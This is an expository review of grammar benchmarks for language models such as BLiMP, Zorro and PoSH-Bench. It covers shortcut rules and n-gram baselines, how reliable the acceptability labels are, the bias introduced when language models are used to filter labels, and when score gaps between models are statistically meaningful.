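To find out how well shortcuts could do on grammar tests, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule about the position, spelling or presence of words for each paradigm in two benchmarks, BLiMP and Zorro. Philip Huebner and colleagues built Zorro in 2021 for small models that learn from speech to children. It has 23 paradigms covering 13 phenomena. According to *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), its builders picked only words that are whole items in such a model's vocabulary.

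One Zorro paradigm tests agreement across a prepositional phrase. Its first sentence is *the lie on the foot is flat .*, where *lie* is a noun. The rule checks whether the second word ends in *s* and whether the third-last word, counting the full stop as a word, is *are*, *were* or *do*. It accepts the sentence if the two answers match. Here the words are *lie* and *is*, so both answers are "no" and the rule accepts the sentence. Changing only *lie* to *lies*, or only *is* to *are*, would make the answers differ, and the rule would reject the sentence. The rule chooses correctly in 98.4% of the pairs, but it fails on *feet* and *children*, plurals without a final *s*.

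The rule for BLiMP's *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself* is stranger. It accepts a sentence if an even number of its words end in *s*. The good sentence has two such words, *girls* and *themselves*, and the bad one has only *girls*. The rule also works for a singular subject, because neither *girl* nor *herself* ends in *s*, and zero is even. It is right about 80% of the time.

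The rules averaged 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, with perfect scores on 14 paradigms in each. Some rules just choose the shorter sentence of the pair, and others choose the longer one. Much of both tests is therefore solvable without any notion of a subject or a clause, though this doesn't show that a language model solves them this way. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote the rules paradigm by paradigm, already knowing the answers.

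Different paradigms can also require opposite choices, which makes a single shortcut less useful. Some of BLiMP's filler-gap pairs require a question word and others require *that*, so a model that always gave question words a low probability would fail the first kind and pass the second. BabyBERTa, a small model that Huebner's team trained on about five million words of speech to children, shows the same split as the models in the original BLiMP tests. It scored 91% and 92% on the two paradigms that require *that*, and 29% and 15% on the two that require a question word.

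### A model with a five-word window

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also compared BabyBERTa with 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. One learned from the words of BabyBERTa's training text, and the other only from their parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the last row of the table, a pair counts as correct if at least one of the two 5-gram models got it right.

| Model | Accuracy on Zorro | Zorro paradigms where it beat BabyBERTa | Accuracy on BLiMP | BLiMP paradigms where it beat BabyBERTa |
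|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | | 60.72% | |
| 5-gram, words | 63.44% | 8 of 23 | 50.72% | 18 of 67 |
| 5-gram, parts of speech | 57.59% | 8 of 23 | 37.93% | 10 of 67 |
| At least one 5-gram right | 83.43% | 14 of 23 | 68.32% | 48 of 67 |

At least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa in 11 Zorro paradigms and 23 BLiMP paradigms. The numbers here follow the paper's tables, which disagree with its text on two figures. The text gives 21 BLiMP paradigms instead of 23, and it lists the 5-gram model's Zorro score as 78.91%, which is BabyBERTa's score.

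That second slip affects the argument because the text compares the 78.91% with the 60.5% that a 5-gram model trained on about three billion words scored on BLiMP, and treats the difference as a sign that Zorro is a much weaker test. With the correct figure of 63.44%, most of the difference disappears. Zorro still looks weaker because the hand-written rules do better on it than on BLiMP, and the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on a larger share of its paradigms.

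The paper concludes that simple baselines can readily match models trained on child-sized data, but the table supports a weaker claim. BabyBERTa leads the 5-gram model trained on words by about 15 points on Zorro and 10 on BLiMP, where the 5-gram model does no better than guessing. In most of the BLiMP paradigms where a 5-gram model won, BabyBERTa scored below 60%. The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because if two people guessed by tossing coins, at least one of them would be right 75% of the time. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say this row is not a fair comparison, yet still read it as a sign that the paradigms depend on surface properties.

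### Testing on linguists' own examples

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend LI-Adger, a data set of 519 sentence types, 300 from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight sentences with the same structure but different words, written by hand to avoid implausible meanings. The types form 255 contrasts, compared with 67 in BLiMP.

People had rated these sentences in earlier studies, and the ratings vary by degree. Researchers express them as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.

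| Sentence | Marked in the source as | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| John tried to win. | acceptable | 1.45 |
| John tried himself to win. | unacceptable | −0.87 |
| Melissa seems to be happy. | acceptable | 1.20 |
| It seems that Melissa is happy. | acceptable | 1.00 |
| Melissa seems that is happy. | unacceptable | −1.14 |
| Sarah counted the change accurately. | acceptable | 1.23 |
| Sarah accurately counted the change. | unacceptable | 1.21 |

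The ratings for the two sentences about Sarah are nearly equal, although the source marks one as unacceptable. A benchmark that only records which sentence is better would not show how close the ratings are.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues arranged the sentences into 2,391 pairs and scored several BERT-like models on them. All the models fell further short of human performance than models had on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did about as well as the BabyBERTa models when scored with SLOR, a measure that corrects for length and word frequency. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues remark that if successes count for more than failures, the trigram model is as suitable a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa. But Warstadt and Bowman's argument applies to models that learn the grammar, and neither the trigram model nor BabyBERTa came close to human performance.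 The comparison was also uneven, because the trigram model had learned from 100 million words, far more than BabyBERTa.

They also measured how consistently people and models rated sentences of the same type. The eight sentences of a type share a structure, so someone who judges by structure should rate them about equally. People's ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations within a type. The neural models' scores varied more, from 0.451 for the BabyBERTa trained on Wikipedia to 0.554 for a large version of BERT. Variation seemed to grow with the amount of training and with accuracy.

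This is weaker evidence than it seems, because string probability depends on how likely anyone is to express the message. It should therefore change when the words change, even in a model with perfect knowledge of English grammar. The trigram model's results also undermine the measure. Its raw log probabilities varied by only 0.331, so the model with the shortest context looks the most human by this measure. Its SLOR scores varied by 0.599, more than those of any neural model.

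The correlations between models are harder to dismiss. Across sentence types, the neural models' average scores agreed closely with one another and much less with people's ratings. BabyBERTa's scores correlated especially strongly with the trigram model's raw log probabilities. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because long sentences and rare words lower both models' scores. But the agreement also fits the idea that BabyBERTa had mostly learned which words tend to occur together.

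### How much of the criticism survives

Hu and colleagues' warning about loosely matched pairs is relevant to the LI-Adger accuracies, but it is hard to say how many pairs it affects. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe each pair as matched in vocabulary. Hu and colleagues' example, with the bruised apples and the submarine, comes from a pool that combines the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences with another collection, so it may not be a *Linguistic Inquiry* pair.

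Hu and colleagues' own study comes closest to repeating the 2023 study on larger models, and its result is better for the models, whose probability gaps correlated with the gaps in people's ratings. However, Hu and colleagues did not measure variation within a sentence type or include a trigram model, so they did not retest either of the findings that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues considered most suspicious.

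Their reply doesn't address the hand-written rules and the 5-gram models. Mismatched pairs can explain why a competent model fails, but not why such simple methods succeed. The rules' 84% on BLiMP is also a property of the benchmark, so it won't change as language models improve. Bazin and colleagues report that the best small model in their review, GPT-BERT, reached 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Averages like these cannot by themselves show that a model has learned sentence structure.

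There is direct evidence that models of this size tend to rely on shortcuts. Bazin and colleagues describe a test called MSGS, which checks whether a model tends to generalise from surface features, such as whether *the* comes before *a*, or from syntactic ones, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. Most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge leaned towards surface features, though the winner of the 100-million-word track leaned slightly towards syntax. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute nor confirm the poverty of the stimulus argument.

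### Closing the loopholes

A model could get full marks on BLiMP's subject-verb agreement pairs by always making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. Kodner and colleagues found that the subject and verb are next to each other in two-thirds of these pairs, as in *Most legislatures haven't disliked children*. The rest put a distractor noun in between, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*, but the correct noun is still always the leftmost one. A better test needs sentences where agreeing with the leftmost noun gives the wrong answer. The next table compares this shortcut with "agree with the nearest noun". Its first two sentences are from BLiMP and the others are invented.

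| Beginning of sentence | Verb should be | Leftmost noun | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most legislatures … | plural | right | right |
| A niece of most senators … | singular | right | wrong |
| The teacher said that the girls … | plural | wrong | right |
| The students that the teacher near the doors … | singular | wrong | wrong |

BabyBERTa scored only 29% and 36% on BLiMP's two distractor paradigms, as one would expect from a model that often matches the verb to the nearest noun. The distractors exposed that shortcut, but they would not have exposed a model that matched the verb to the leftmost noun, which BabyBERTa evidently did not do.

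Kumon and Yanaka found more evidence that the distractor items are the informative ones. They amplified several attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in Pythia 1B. Its accuracy on BLiMP's agreement pairs rose, and the whole gain came from pairs with distractors. Pairs without distractors may have been too easy to leave room for improvement. They also used only pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens, so a model could not score well by favoring the shorter sentence.

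Nested sentences like the last one in the table block both shortcuts. Lappin describes a sharp drop in accuracy when a three-word phrase separated an embedded subject from its verb, but also reports that a large model outperformed people on almost all nested agreement structures. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that the remaining errors on complex sentences may come from models using specific patterns instead of a general rule. But people also find these sentences difficult, and they may know the rule but lose track of the subject, so the models' errors could have either cause.

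An n-gram baseline is the cheapest control, and some recent benchmarks include one. *BLiMPPI* (2026), for example, trains 5-gram models for its multilingual test of words like *ever*. The most useful recent example is PoSH-Bench, which Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built around four phenomena that feature in arguments about innate grammar. They trained 5-gram models and small Transformers on the same child-oriented text. These are the percentages of pairs that each got right:

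| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million words | 5-gram, 100 million words | Transformer, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58 | 68 | 64 | 82 |
| Question formation | 61 | 56 | 58 | 52 |
| Binding | 45 | 53 | 43 | 73 |
| *Wanna* | 77 | 78 | 74 | 92 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that Transformers score above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, and infer that they can extract hierarchical regularities. This inference is less convincing because a 5-gram model averages 60% with the same amount of training data, close to the Transformer's 64%. The *wanna* pairs, which contrast *When do you wanna laugh?* with the ungrammatical *Who do you wanna laugh?*, are particularly easy for a 5-gram model because each question is only five words long. At 100 million words, the Transformer is well ahead of the 5-gram model on every phenomenon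 except question formation, where it is still close to chance.

A low n-gram score does not rule out every shortcut. The binding pairs include *The boy said the girl likes herself*, with *himself* as the wrong version, and *The boy said the girl's dad likes himself*, with *herself* as the wrong version. Yang and colleagues balanced the genders, so always choosing *himself* does not help. Matching the first noun also fails, because it gives *himself* in the sentence about the girl. But in both sentences the correct reflexive matches the last noun before *likes*. A 5-gram model counts particular word sequences, so it cannot apply this rule to words it has rarely seen together, whereas a Transformer might. The Transformer's 73% could therefore reflect either this shortcut or the binding rule. Pairs with a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in *The sister of the king admires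 herself*, would help to distinguish the two.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored over 90% on all nine subcategories of PoSH-Bench. One of them, question formation, requires a model to prefer *Will the man who did read the book leave?* to *Did the man who read the table will leave?* The words *the table will leave* are fine by themselves, and the mistake shows only when they are connected with *Did* at the start, so a model that used only five words at a time would miss it. A single shortcut would also have trouble with islands, binding, *wanna* and questions all at once, so testing varied structures is a stronger control than adding thousands of pairs from one template.

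Linguists have discussed questions like these for decades, however, and a model trained on huge amounts of text has probably seen many correct examples. Yang and colleagues addressed this in their small models by removing every training sentence that directly demonstrated one of the four patterns, which made no consistent difference to accuracy. Outside researchers cannot filter GPT-5.4's training text this way, so its scores are good evidence that it handles these structures but little evidence of what it needed to see to learn them.

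## Who decides which sentence is correct?

If a benchmark's label is wrong, a model that has learned how people speak loses a point. Benchmark builders get labels from several sources, each with its own weaknesses.

### Where labels come from

CoLA takes its labels from linguists' published examples. The linguist who invented an example has usually also judged it, perhaps after asking a few colleagues. Dąbrowska (2010), in *Naive v. expert intuitions*, likens this to a drug trial in which one person is both patient and doctor and knows who got the real drug. Linguists who know what their theory predicts may hear what they expect to hear. They may also have come across a bad construction so often that it starts to sound fine, and some admit to having memorised the standard verdicts. Warstadt and colleagues took no side in the dispute over how reliable such judgments are, but they ran a small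 check of CoLA's labels with human judges.

With a template, a linguist judges a pattern once and a script applies that judgment to 1,000 pairs. The judgment may not be right for every word the script picks. Many of BLiMP's argument-structure pairs depend on whether a verb can take an object, and *BLiMP* notes that verbs often have a second use that breaks the rule. For example, *boast* normally takes no object, but it has one in *The spa boasts 10 pools*.

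Some test builders change one word in a corpus sentence, then label the original correct and the changed version wrong. Either label can be wrong. Many English speakers accept both *The majority of voters support the plan* and *The majority of voters supports the plan*, so changing one to the other may not create an error. And if the original writer made an agreement mistake, the test will count the mistaken sentence as correct. MultiBLiMP builds pairs for 101 languages from annotated corpora, and Tang and Qu point out that nobody has validated those pairs with human judges.

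Labels that follow a prescriptive norm reflect what an authority recommends, which may differ from what speakers do. In one pair from QFrBLiMP, the Quebec French benchmark, the sentence labeled correct is *La majorité des amis de Pierre organisent une fête* ("Most of Pierre's friends are throwing a party"), with a plural verb. Half of the native speakers who judged the pair preferred the singular *organise*. Such labels are reasonable for a publisher who wants a model to write standard French, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned what speakers know.

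### Do ordinary speakers agree with linguists?

Critics have complained for decades that linguists' informal judgments let too many false claims into the literature. To check this, Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 distinct American English data points in Adger's textbook *Core Syntax* on 440 people without linguistic training. Participants either answered yes-or-no questions or did magnitude estimation, rating each sentence relative to a reference sentence. If the reference is worth 100, a sentence that seems twice as good gets 200. Even if every mismatch is counted as an error in the textbook, at least 98% of the data points replicated.

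Textbooks mostly contain well-established examples, so research articles are a harder test. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew 150 contrasts at random from articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. Each contrast paired a sentence that its author had marked as bad with a better one. For each contrast, they tested eight pairs with the same structure, nearly all matched in vocabulary, so that no result depended on one odd choice of words. They recruited 936 people online, 312 for each of three tasks: magnitude estimation, rating sentences from 1 to 7, and choosing the better sentence of a pair.

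One contrast was a repeat, leaving 149. The average response matched the linguist's judgment in 147 contrasts with magnitude estimation, 144 with the seven-point scale and 145 with the choice between two sentences. Some of those differences were too small to be reliable, and the agreement rate ranged from 85% to 99% depending on the task and the statistical test. Sprouse and colleagues consider 95% the best estimate, with a margin of error of about five and a half points. That estimate comes from the choice task, which is the closest to how linguists compare sentences and the best at detecting small differences.

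Eight contrasts failed on that measure. In all three tasks, people preferred *There is likely a man to appear*, which a 2004 article had marked as unacceptable, to *There is likely to appear a man*. They saw no reliable difference between *To whom did you give what?*, also marked as unacceptable, and *What did you give to whom?*

The experiments don't show who was right in these cases. Untrained participants might misread a sentence that works only with a certain intonation. Even when linguists and ordinary speakers agree, both could be reacting to implausible wording rather than grammar. The study covered only the simplest kind of judgment, which made up about 48% of the English data in the journal, and left out judgments about what a sentence means or who a pronoun refers to. The cognitive scientist Edward Gibson and his colleagues, who retested 100 contrasts from the same ten years of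 the journal, wrote that there was still no consensus on how often published judgments are wrong.

The 95% figure applies to pairs of sentences, and agreement is lower when sentences are labeled one at a time, as in CoLA. Sprouse and colleagues took 285 sentence types that linguists had either starred or left unmarked and looked for the cutoff in people's average ratings that best separated the two groups. That cutoff disagreed with the linguists' labels on 28 types with magnitude estimation and 27 with the seven-point scale, almost 10% in each case. They suspect that this overstates the disagreement, because one linguist may star a sentence that another would accept. Still, a cutoff on human ratings reproduced about 90% of the linguists' labels, a much better result than Leivada and colleagues got on other data with cutoffs on string probability.

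### Judgments come in degrees

A yes-or-no label also hides how strongly people accept or reject a sentence. Juzek collected human ratings for part of CoLA in 2024 and found that they varied systematically by degree. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) cites this result and lists other influences on ratings, including how common a sentence's words and patterns are, how plausible and complex it is, and whether there is a more usual way to say the same thing. Ratings also depend on how much a person reads and whether they have training in linguistics.

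Dąbrowska's evidence on training concerns questions that reach into a subordinate clause, such as *What do you think it means?* Linguists have built much of modern syntactic theory on this construction, but they meet different examples of it from everyone else:

| Feature of the question | 423 questions from British speech | 87 examples from linguistics texts |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb is *think* or *say* | 86% | 67% |
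| *That* introduces the subordinate clause | 5% | 52% |
| Question reaches across two or more clause boundaries | 0% | 9% |

No one in the sample of speech said anything like Chomsky's *Who did Mary hope that Tom would tell Bill that he should visit?*

Dąbrowska compared linguists' ratings of questions with ratings she had collected earlier from untrained speakers. Some of the questions began with *do you think* or *did you say*. Others departed from that pattern in one way, for example by using *believe* instead of *think*, or in every way at once. According to Weissweiler and colleagues' summary, untrained speakers were more sensitive to the particular words. This may be because linguists are committed to the idea that sentences with the same structure are equally grammatical, or just because they have got used to the unusual examples. Dąbrowska left open which explanation is right, but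 she concluded that syntacticians should not test theories on their own intuitions.

This is less of a problem for minimal pairs than it seems, because her study was mainly about differences among sentences that linguists consider fully grammatical, and a pair needs only an ungrammatical sentence that sounds worse than its partner. It becomes a problem when the gap between the two is small, as it was for *Sarah accurately counted the change* and its partner.

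Whether a sentence is acceptable can depend on dialect. *BLiMP* counts *Suzy don't lie* as unacceptable, although some English speakers would accept it, and acknowledges that the benchmark could penalise a model that follows another dialect. Acceptability can also depend on context. *Watched some TV, then went to bed* has no subject, but it is a good answer to *What did you do last night?* Most benchmarks show each sentence alone, so neither the model nor the human judge can take context into account.

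### What BLiMP's 96.4% means

BLiMP checked a sample of its labels on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For five pairs from each paradigm, 20 self-reported native English speakers in the United States chose the more acceptable sentence. A paradigm stayed in the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs. Two paradigms failed, leaving 67 in the benchmark.

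*BLiMP* reports agreement in two ways. The majority of judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable in 96.4% of pairs, and individual judgments matched the label 88.6% of the time. The second figure is lower because it counts the judges who disagreed with the majority. If 13 of 20 people choose the labeled sentence, the pair counts as a full success in the first figure and as 65% in the second. The published human score is the 88.6%, which reflects both real disagreement and careless answers. On one paradigm about islands, individual judgments matched the label only 61% of the time. The sentences it labels acceptable include *Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed*.

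In November 2026, Tang and Qu reanalysed the individual judgments that BLiMP's builders had released. They call a label unsupported if at most half of the judges chose the sentence it favors. By that definition, 19 of the 348 pairs in that data, or 5.5%, have unsupported labels, compared with the 3.6% implied by BLiMP's figure.

The two percentages probably differ because they cover different pairs and treat ties differently. Five pairs from each of 67 paradigms make 335, and 96.4% of 335 leaves 12 pairs without a majority for the label. The released file has 13 more pairs than that 335 and lists 70 paradigms. If it still contains the two paradigms that failed, they would add at least four unsupported pairs, since each failed on two or more. Tang and Qu also count a pair as unsupported when the votes split evenly, as they did for *James is pleasant to flee from*. The BLiMP paper does not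 say how ties were counted.

A model that always sided with the majority of speakers would get 329 of the 348 pairs right, or about 94.5%, if ties counted against it. To score higher, it would have to choose the benchmark's label on pairs where at least half of the speakers didn't. A score of 98% on these pairs would therefore show closer agreement with the benchmark's builders than with the public. The score that a model siding with the majority would get on all 67,000 pairs is uncertain, because the judges saw only about five pairs in every thousand. The judgments were also noisy. When Tang and Qu split the judges at random into two halves, the correlation between the halves' support for each label was only 0.54, so another group of 20 people would probably reject a somewhat different set of labels.

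### Using language models to check the labels

Paying 20 people to judge every pair is expensive, and for many languages they are hard to find. Language models could judge the pairs instead. Tang and Qu tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on the 348 English pairs and on 1,693 French pairs from QFrBLiMP, each judged by 12 native speakers. Of the French labels, 112 (6.6%) were unsupported.

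Each model checked the labels in two ways. In the first, it was given both sentences, chose the better one, and flagged the pair if its choice differed from the label. In the second, it rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without being shown the other, and flagged the pair unless the sentence labeled correct got the higher rating. Tang and Qu also took a majority vote of the three models' choices. For comparison, they drew groups of one, three and five people from the human judges and measured both the models and these groups against the remaining judges.

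| Who checks the labels | English: agreement with the remaining judges | English: unsupported labels caught | French: agreement with the remaining judges | French: unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 87% | 47% | 86% | 50% |
| Three people | 92% | 46% | 91% | 50% |
| Five people | 93% | 44% | 93% | 49% |
| One language model, choosing | 94–95% | 9–20% | 90–91% | 38–46% |
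| One language model, rating | 81–90% | 38–52% | 74–79% | 68–75% |
| Three language models, majority choice | 95% | 11% | 92% | 39% |

In English, the models that chose between sentences agreed with the human majority more often than five people did, but they missed most of the bad labels. Overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a checker can find bad labels, because nearly all labels are right. A checker that approved every label would agree with the majority about 94.5% of the time without catching any bad ones.

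Asking models to rate sentences caught more bad labels but raised many more false alarms. The models that did this flagged between 5% and 23% of the pairs whose labels at least three quarters of the judges supported, depending on the model and the language. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, no model did better than a panel of three people in either language. The English set had only 19 bad labels, so the gap between the best model and that panel could be due to chance. In a later test, Tang and Qu showed the models the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. At best, this made the models about as useful as one human judge.

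### Why the mistakes favor the models

Random mistakes by a checker would do limited harm, but Tang and Qu suspected that the mistakes were not random, because the checking models and the models under test learn from similar text and may share preferences. They first chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter, since these had done best on the English labels. They then used string probability to score all the pairs with ten open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

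They then looked only at pairs whose labels most human judges supported. The ten models were on average 18.9 points less accurate on the pairs the filter flagged than on those it accepted. The gap had the same direction for all 70 combinations of tested model and checker. So a test builder who trusted the filter would throw out many valid pairs, and these would tend to be the ones that models get wrong.

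This happened with one French pair. Nearly all the judges preferred *Les copinages ont occupé la moitié de l'émission !* to the same sentence with the English loanword *plugs* in place of *copinages*. Six of the seven checkers flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models gave the sentence labeled correct the higher probability.

The sentences in this pair differ in word choice. The Quebec judges were asked which sentence was well written, whereas BLiMP's judges chose the more natural one. Part of the French gap may therefore reflect models that don't follow Quebec's written norm, and most of the flagged pairs were French. But the gap was 15.7 points on the English pairs alone, with a wide margin of error because the filter flagged only 23 supported English pairs.

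Some of the gap would appear with any checker, since pairs that make people hesitate are also harder for models. The gap was 13.7 points when one person flagged the pairs and 21.7 when three people voted. The main filter's gap was 19.5 points in this comparison, which is between the two, so it is not evidence of a special bias on its own. The models that chose between sentences provide better evidence of bias, because they flagged about as many pairs as three people did but their gaps were 6 to 10 points larger, although for one of the three models the difference could have been chance.

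Deleting every pair that the main filter flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. In the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, a quarter of the benchmark. Only 85 of them had unsupported labels, and the filter missed 27 other pairs with unsupported labels. All ten models scored higher on the filtered version, by 3.4 points on average, than on a version from which Tang and Qu removed only the pairs whose labels people rejected. On the English pairs, where the filter removed only 31, the average was the same for both versions.

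The order of the ten models hardly changed. Tang and Qu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it never fell below 0.87. The filtered benchmark would therefore work almost as well for finding out which of two models is better. But it would overstate how much grammar the models have learned, and many of the pairs that could have corrected this would be gone.

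Tang and Qu then repeated the test in Dutch, fixing the prompts, models, filter and criteria in advance. They used 756 pairs from BLiMP-NL, whose judges had rated single sentences from 1 to 7 without seeing both halves of a pair. They counted a label as supported if a random rating of the acceptable sentence had a better than even chance of being higher than a random rating of the unacceptable one. Among the supported pairs, the ten models scored 13.4 points lower on those the filter had flagged. Removing all the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random did.

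The Dutch results are weaker in two respects. Average accuracy was almost the same whether people or the language model filtered the pairs, and only one of the seven checkers had a gap clearly larger than a single human rater's. The ten tested models were also small, so larger ones may not fail on the same pairs. Tang and Qu recommend sending the pairs that a language model flags to several human judges instead of deleting them, and publishing each judge's answers so that others can check the labels.

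## When do grammar tests tell one model from another?

When Tang and Qu removed doubtful pairs from a benchmark, the order of the ten models they tested hardly changed, so a test can rank models even if some of its labels are wrong. But the ranking is reliable only if the gaps between the scores are too large to be due to chance. This requires that the models miss a fair number of pairs and that weak models can't get the answers from neighbouring words alone. Testers also have to measure every model in the same way, on enough pairs that don't just repeat one another.

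### When a gap is too small to count

Suppose two models take the same test of 1,000 pairs. Model A gets 97.0% right and Model B gets 97.6%, which would put B first on a leaderboard. Here is how their answers compare, in invented numbers:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 950 | 20 |
| A wrong | 26 | 4 |

The models have the same result on 954 pairs, so those pairs don't help to rank them. On the other 46, B was right 26 times and A 20 times. If the models were equally good, each of these 46 pairs would be like a coin toss. The gap between heads and tails in n tosses has a standard error of √n, which is about 6.8 for 46 tosses, and B's lead is only 6. Two equally good models that disagreed on 46 pairs would be at least this far apart nearly half the time. To lead by two standard errors, B would have to win at least 30 of the 46.

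A high score also leaves little room for another model to do better. Model A missed 30 pairs, so even a perfect model could beat it by only three points, and some of those 30 pairs may be mislabeled.

The calculation assumes that every pair is a fresh piece of evidence, which is rarely true of pairs from one template. Suppose the 1,000 pairs use 50 verbs, with 20 pairs for each, and the two models differ mainly in which verbs they handle well. Statisticians estimate how many independent pairs such a set is worth with the formula

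effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of pairs, m is the number that share a verb, and ρ is the correlation between the models' gap on one pair and their gap on another pair with the same verb. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 pairs are worth 1,000 / 4.8, or about 208. The standard error of B's lead rises from 6.8 pairs to about 15.

*BLiMP* assumes that 1,000 pairs per paradigm are enough to limit random noise, which is reasonable for noise that comes from word choice.

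Some sets are too small to tell similar models apart, even without repetition. *BLiMPPI*, which appeared in October 2026 and tests words like *ever* in 33 languages, has only 13 pairs for Hungarian and six for Indonesian. All twelve multilingual models in its main comparison scored 84.6%, 92.3% or 100% in Hungarian, so each missed two pairs, one or none. A small set can still show a large gap. In Icelandic, with 47 pairs, Aya 32B got 25 right and Gemma 3 27B got 44. Even if the two models disagreed on 25 pairs, the most these scores allow, the gap of 19 would be 3.8 times its standard error.

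### How far apart models were in 2020

The first broad tests had plenty of room. *BLiMP* compared a 5-gram model, an LSTM and two Transformers, Transformer-XL and GPT-2. These are some of the percentages they got right, along with the figures for individual human judges:

| | 5-gram | LSTM | Transformer-XL | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 paradigms | 61.2 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
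| Anaphor agreement | 47.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Ellipsis | 36.9 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Irregular forms | 79.5 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Island effects | 57.2 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 45.5 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 88.1 |

GPT-2 led the next best model by almost 12 points. The LSTM and Transformer-XL tied overall but differed on individual phenomena. Transformer-XL was about 10 points ahead on ellipsis, and the LSTM was 11 points ahead on irregular forms. GPT-2 already did so well on the anaphor pairs that they could not distinguish it from a better model.

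In the same year, Hu and colleagues used their 34 SyntaxGym suites to check whether models that predict text better also do better on syntax. They trained four kinds of neural network and a 5-gram model on 1 to 42 million tokens of news. One of the networks, the RNNG, learns from sentences paired with diagrams of their phrase structure. It predicted text less well than the LSTM at every training size. With 42 million tokens, its perplexity was 69.6 and the LSTM's was 57.1 (lower is better). On the syntactic suites, however, models that had learned from explicit structure outperformed the others. One of them matched a model trained without that structure on about 100 times as much text.

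Hu and colleagues also found that the kind of network mattered more than the amount of training text, but their largest training set was tiny by later standards. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, January 2026) tested 42 newer language models on agreement in 101 languages. Accuracy rose with model size in all four model families the paper plotted, and models did better in languages with more text on the web.

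### English leaves little room

Those newer models are hard to tell apart on English. This table shows the lowest and highest scores on English and on harder material from the same two benchmarks. The MultiBLiMP rows cover ten versions of multilingual models from six families, and the BLiMPPI rows cover twelve multilingual models.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP, English | 96.0% | 99.5% |
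| MultiBLiMP, languages with the least web text | 72.5% | 81.1% |
| BLiMPPI, English | 98.1% | 99.1% |
| BLiMPPI, Icelandic | 53.2% | 93.6% |

On the 212 English pairs in *BLiMPPI*, the weakest of the twelve models missed four and the strongest missed two, although the models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Jumelet and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 99.4% on English and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 99.0%. The larger model was better in most other respects, so its lower score probably reflects chance or a few odd pairs.

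BLiMP scores have also stopped rising, but well below 100%, when testers use string probability. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 got 75% to 80% of its pairs right by log probability per token, which is no better than the 81.5% that GPT-2 got by whole-sentence probability in 2020. The measures differ slightly, but the results suggest that BLiMP scores no longer show how much better newer models are. Poorly matched pairs and doubtful labels may explain part of this.

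Closed models can score near the ceiling even on harder English tests. GPT-5.4 scores over 90% on every part of PoSH-Bench, so a better model could gain less than 10 points on any part.

### Pairs that need more than neighbouring words

*BLiMPPI* takes most of its sentences from treebanks, collections of text annotated with the grammatical structure of each sentence. It selects sentences containing negative polarity items, or words like Polish *nikt* ("nobody") that also need a negative word, and removes or replaces whatever makes those words acceptable. For example, *She does not drink milk anymore* becomes *She drinks milk anymore*. In Turkish, where negation is part of the verb, *yapmadı* ("didn't do") becomes *yaptı* ("did").

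The result is 12,866 pairs. A 5-gram model averaged 63.2% across the languages and the multilingual models averaged 92.0%, so most of the answers are out of reach of a model that sees only a few words at a time. The builders then split the pairs by whether the 5-gram model had got them right. Here are the scores of four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google:

| Model | Pairs the 5-gram model got right | Pairs it got wrong |
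|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The smallest and largest models are 6.4 points apart on the first set of pairs and 16.7 points apart on the second. The split is imprecise because a model that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 63%, and more than half of its correct answers would be luck. Many pairs in the middle column may therefore be as hard as those in the last column, and a cleaner split would probably show a larger difference.

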